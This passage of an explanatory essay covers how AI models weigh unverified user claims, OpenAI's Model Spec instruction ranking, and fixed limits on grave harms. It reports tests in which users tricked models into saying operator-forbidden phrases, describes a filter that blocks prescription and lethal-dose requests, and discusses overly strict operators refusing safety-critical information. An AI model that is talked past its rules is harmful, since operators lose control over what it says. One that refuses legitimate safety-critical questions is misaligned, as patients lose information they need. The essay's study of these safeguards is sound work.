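slightly higher than with pooling. But the minority gets only 0.39. An operator who cares most about the worst-off group should use the same identification to choose between X and Z, which gives both groups an average of 0.65.

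Asking users what they want will often be more accurate than guessing. Users have no reason to lie about whether they want a short or a long answer, but they do have a reason to lie if they are trying to get around a safety rule.

### False claims and fixed limits

Suppose a user says they are a nurse and asks which drug combinations are fatal. Suppose also that an answer is worth 1 unit to a real nurse and does 50 units of harm if the user wants to hurt someone. The threshold rule for sepsis alarms applies here, with a needless refusal as the false alarm, so the model should answer only if the probability of bad intent, q, is below 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. q might be 0.1% behind a hospital's staff login and 5% on a public website. Most people can't get a staff login, so it is better evidence than a typed claim to be a nurse, which anyone can make.

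For this reason, Zhang and colleagues would accept configurations only from authorised people, such as an organisation's safety experts. The company that provides the model would review each configuration and could change it. Ordinary users would receive the adapted model but would not have access to its configuration.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system rules rank second and can vary with the product or the user's age. Instructions from operators, whom OpenAI calls "developers", rank third, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Because operators outrank users, a homework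 service can forbid violent stories and its users can't lift the ban.

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on judgement. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. Operators still direct their applications only within boundaries that OpenAI sets, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

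KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. Even if the model infers from earlier chats that a user of the homework service is an adult, the ban on violent stories still applies.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the Model Spec's absolute prohibitions are unchanged and its ranking is essentially the same. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

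Users can sometimes trick a model into breaking its written rules. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, users tried to make models produce a phrase that the operator had forbidden. They succeeded in about 9% of attempts with gpt-oss-120b, an open chat model, and in 21% with the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI doesn't recommend for chat.

*Aletheia* (2026), which describes a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources, argues that essential limits belong in the software around the model. Its program checks a clinician's text before the model receives it and blocks requests for prescriptions, drug doses and lethal doses. It blocks a text only if it finds signs of both a request and a hazard, so a note that a patient has already received 500 mg of an antibiotic can reach the model.

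The program made no mistakes on 21 test messages, but only nine of them called for a refusal, so the share of dangerous requests it misses could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. Users can't talk such a program out of its rules, even if they are specialists with a good reason to ask.

The same threshold rule explains why no operator should be able to lift the limits on the gravest harms. If the potential harm is 10 million units instead of 50, the probability of bad intent has to be below about one in 10 million, and no login or contract can give that much assurance. OpenAI's absolute prohibitions include help with biological and nuclear weapons, terrorism and child abuse. Fixed limits may block some genuine researchers, which is a reason to keep the list short.

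Operators can also be too strict. OpenAI gives them broad latitude in the 2025 *Model Spec*, trusting that overly restrictive ones will lose customers. That may work for a novelist, who can switch to other writing software, but a patient can't easily leave a hospital whose assistant refuses to discuss the symptoms of an overdose. OpenAI commits to giving people easy access to safety-critical information in its own consumer products, but only encourages other operators to do the same.
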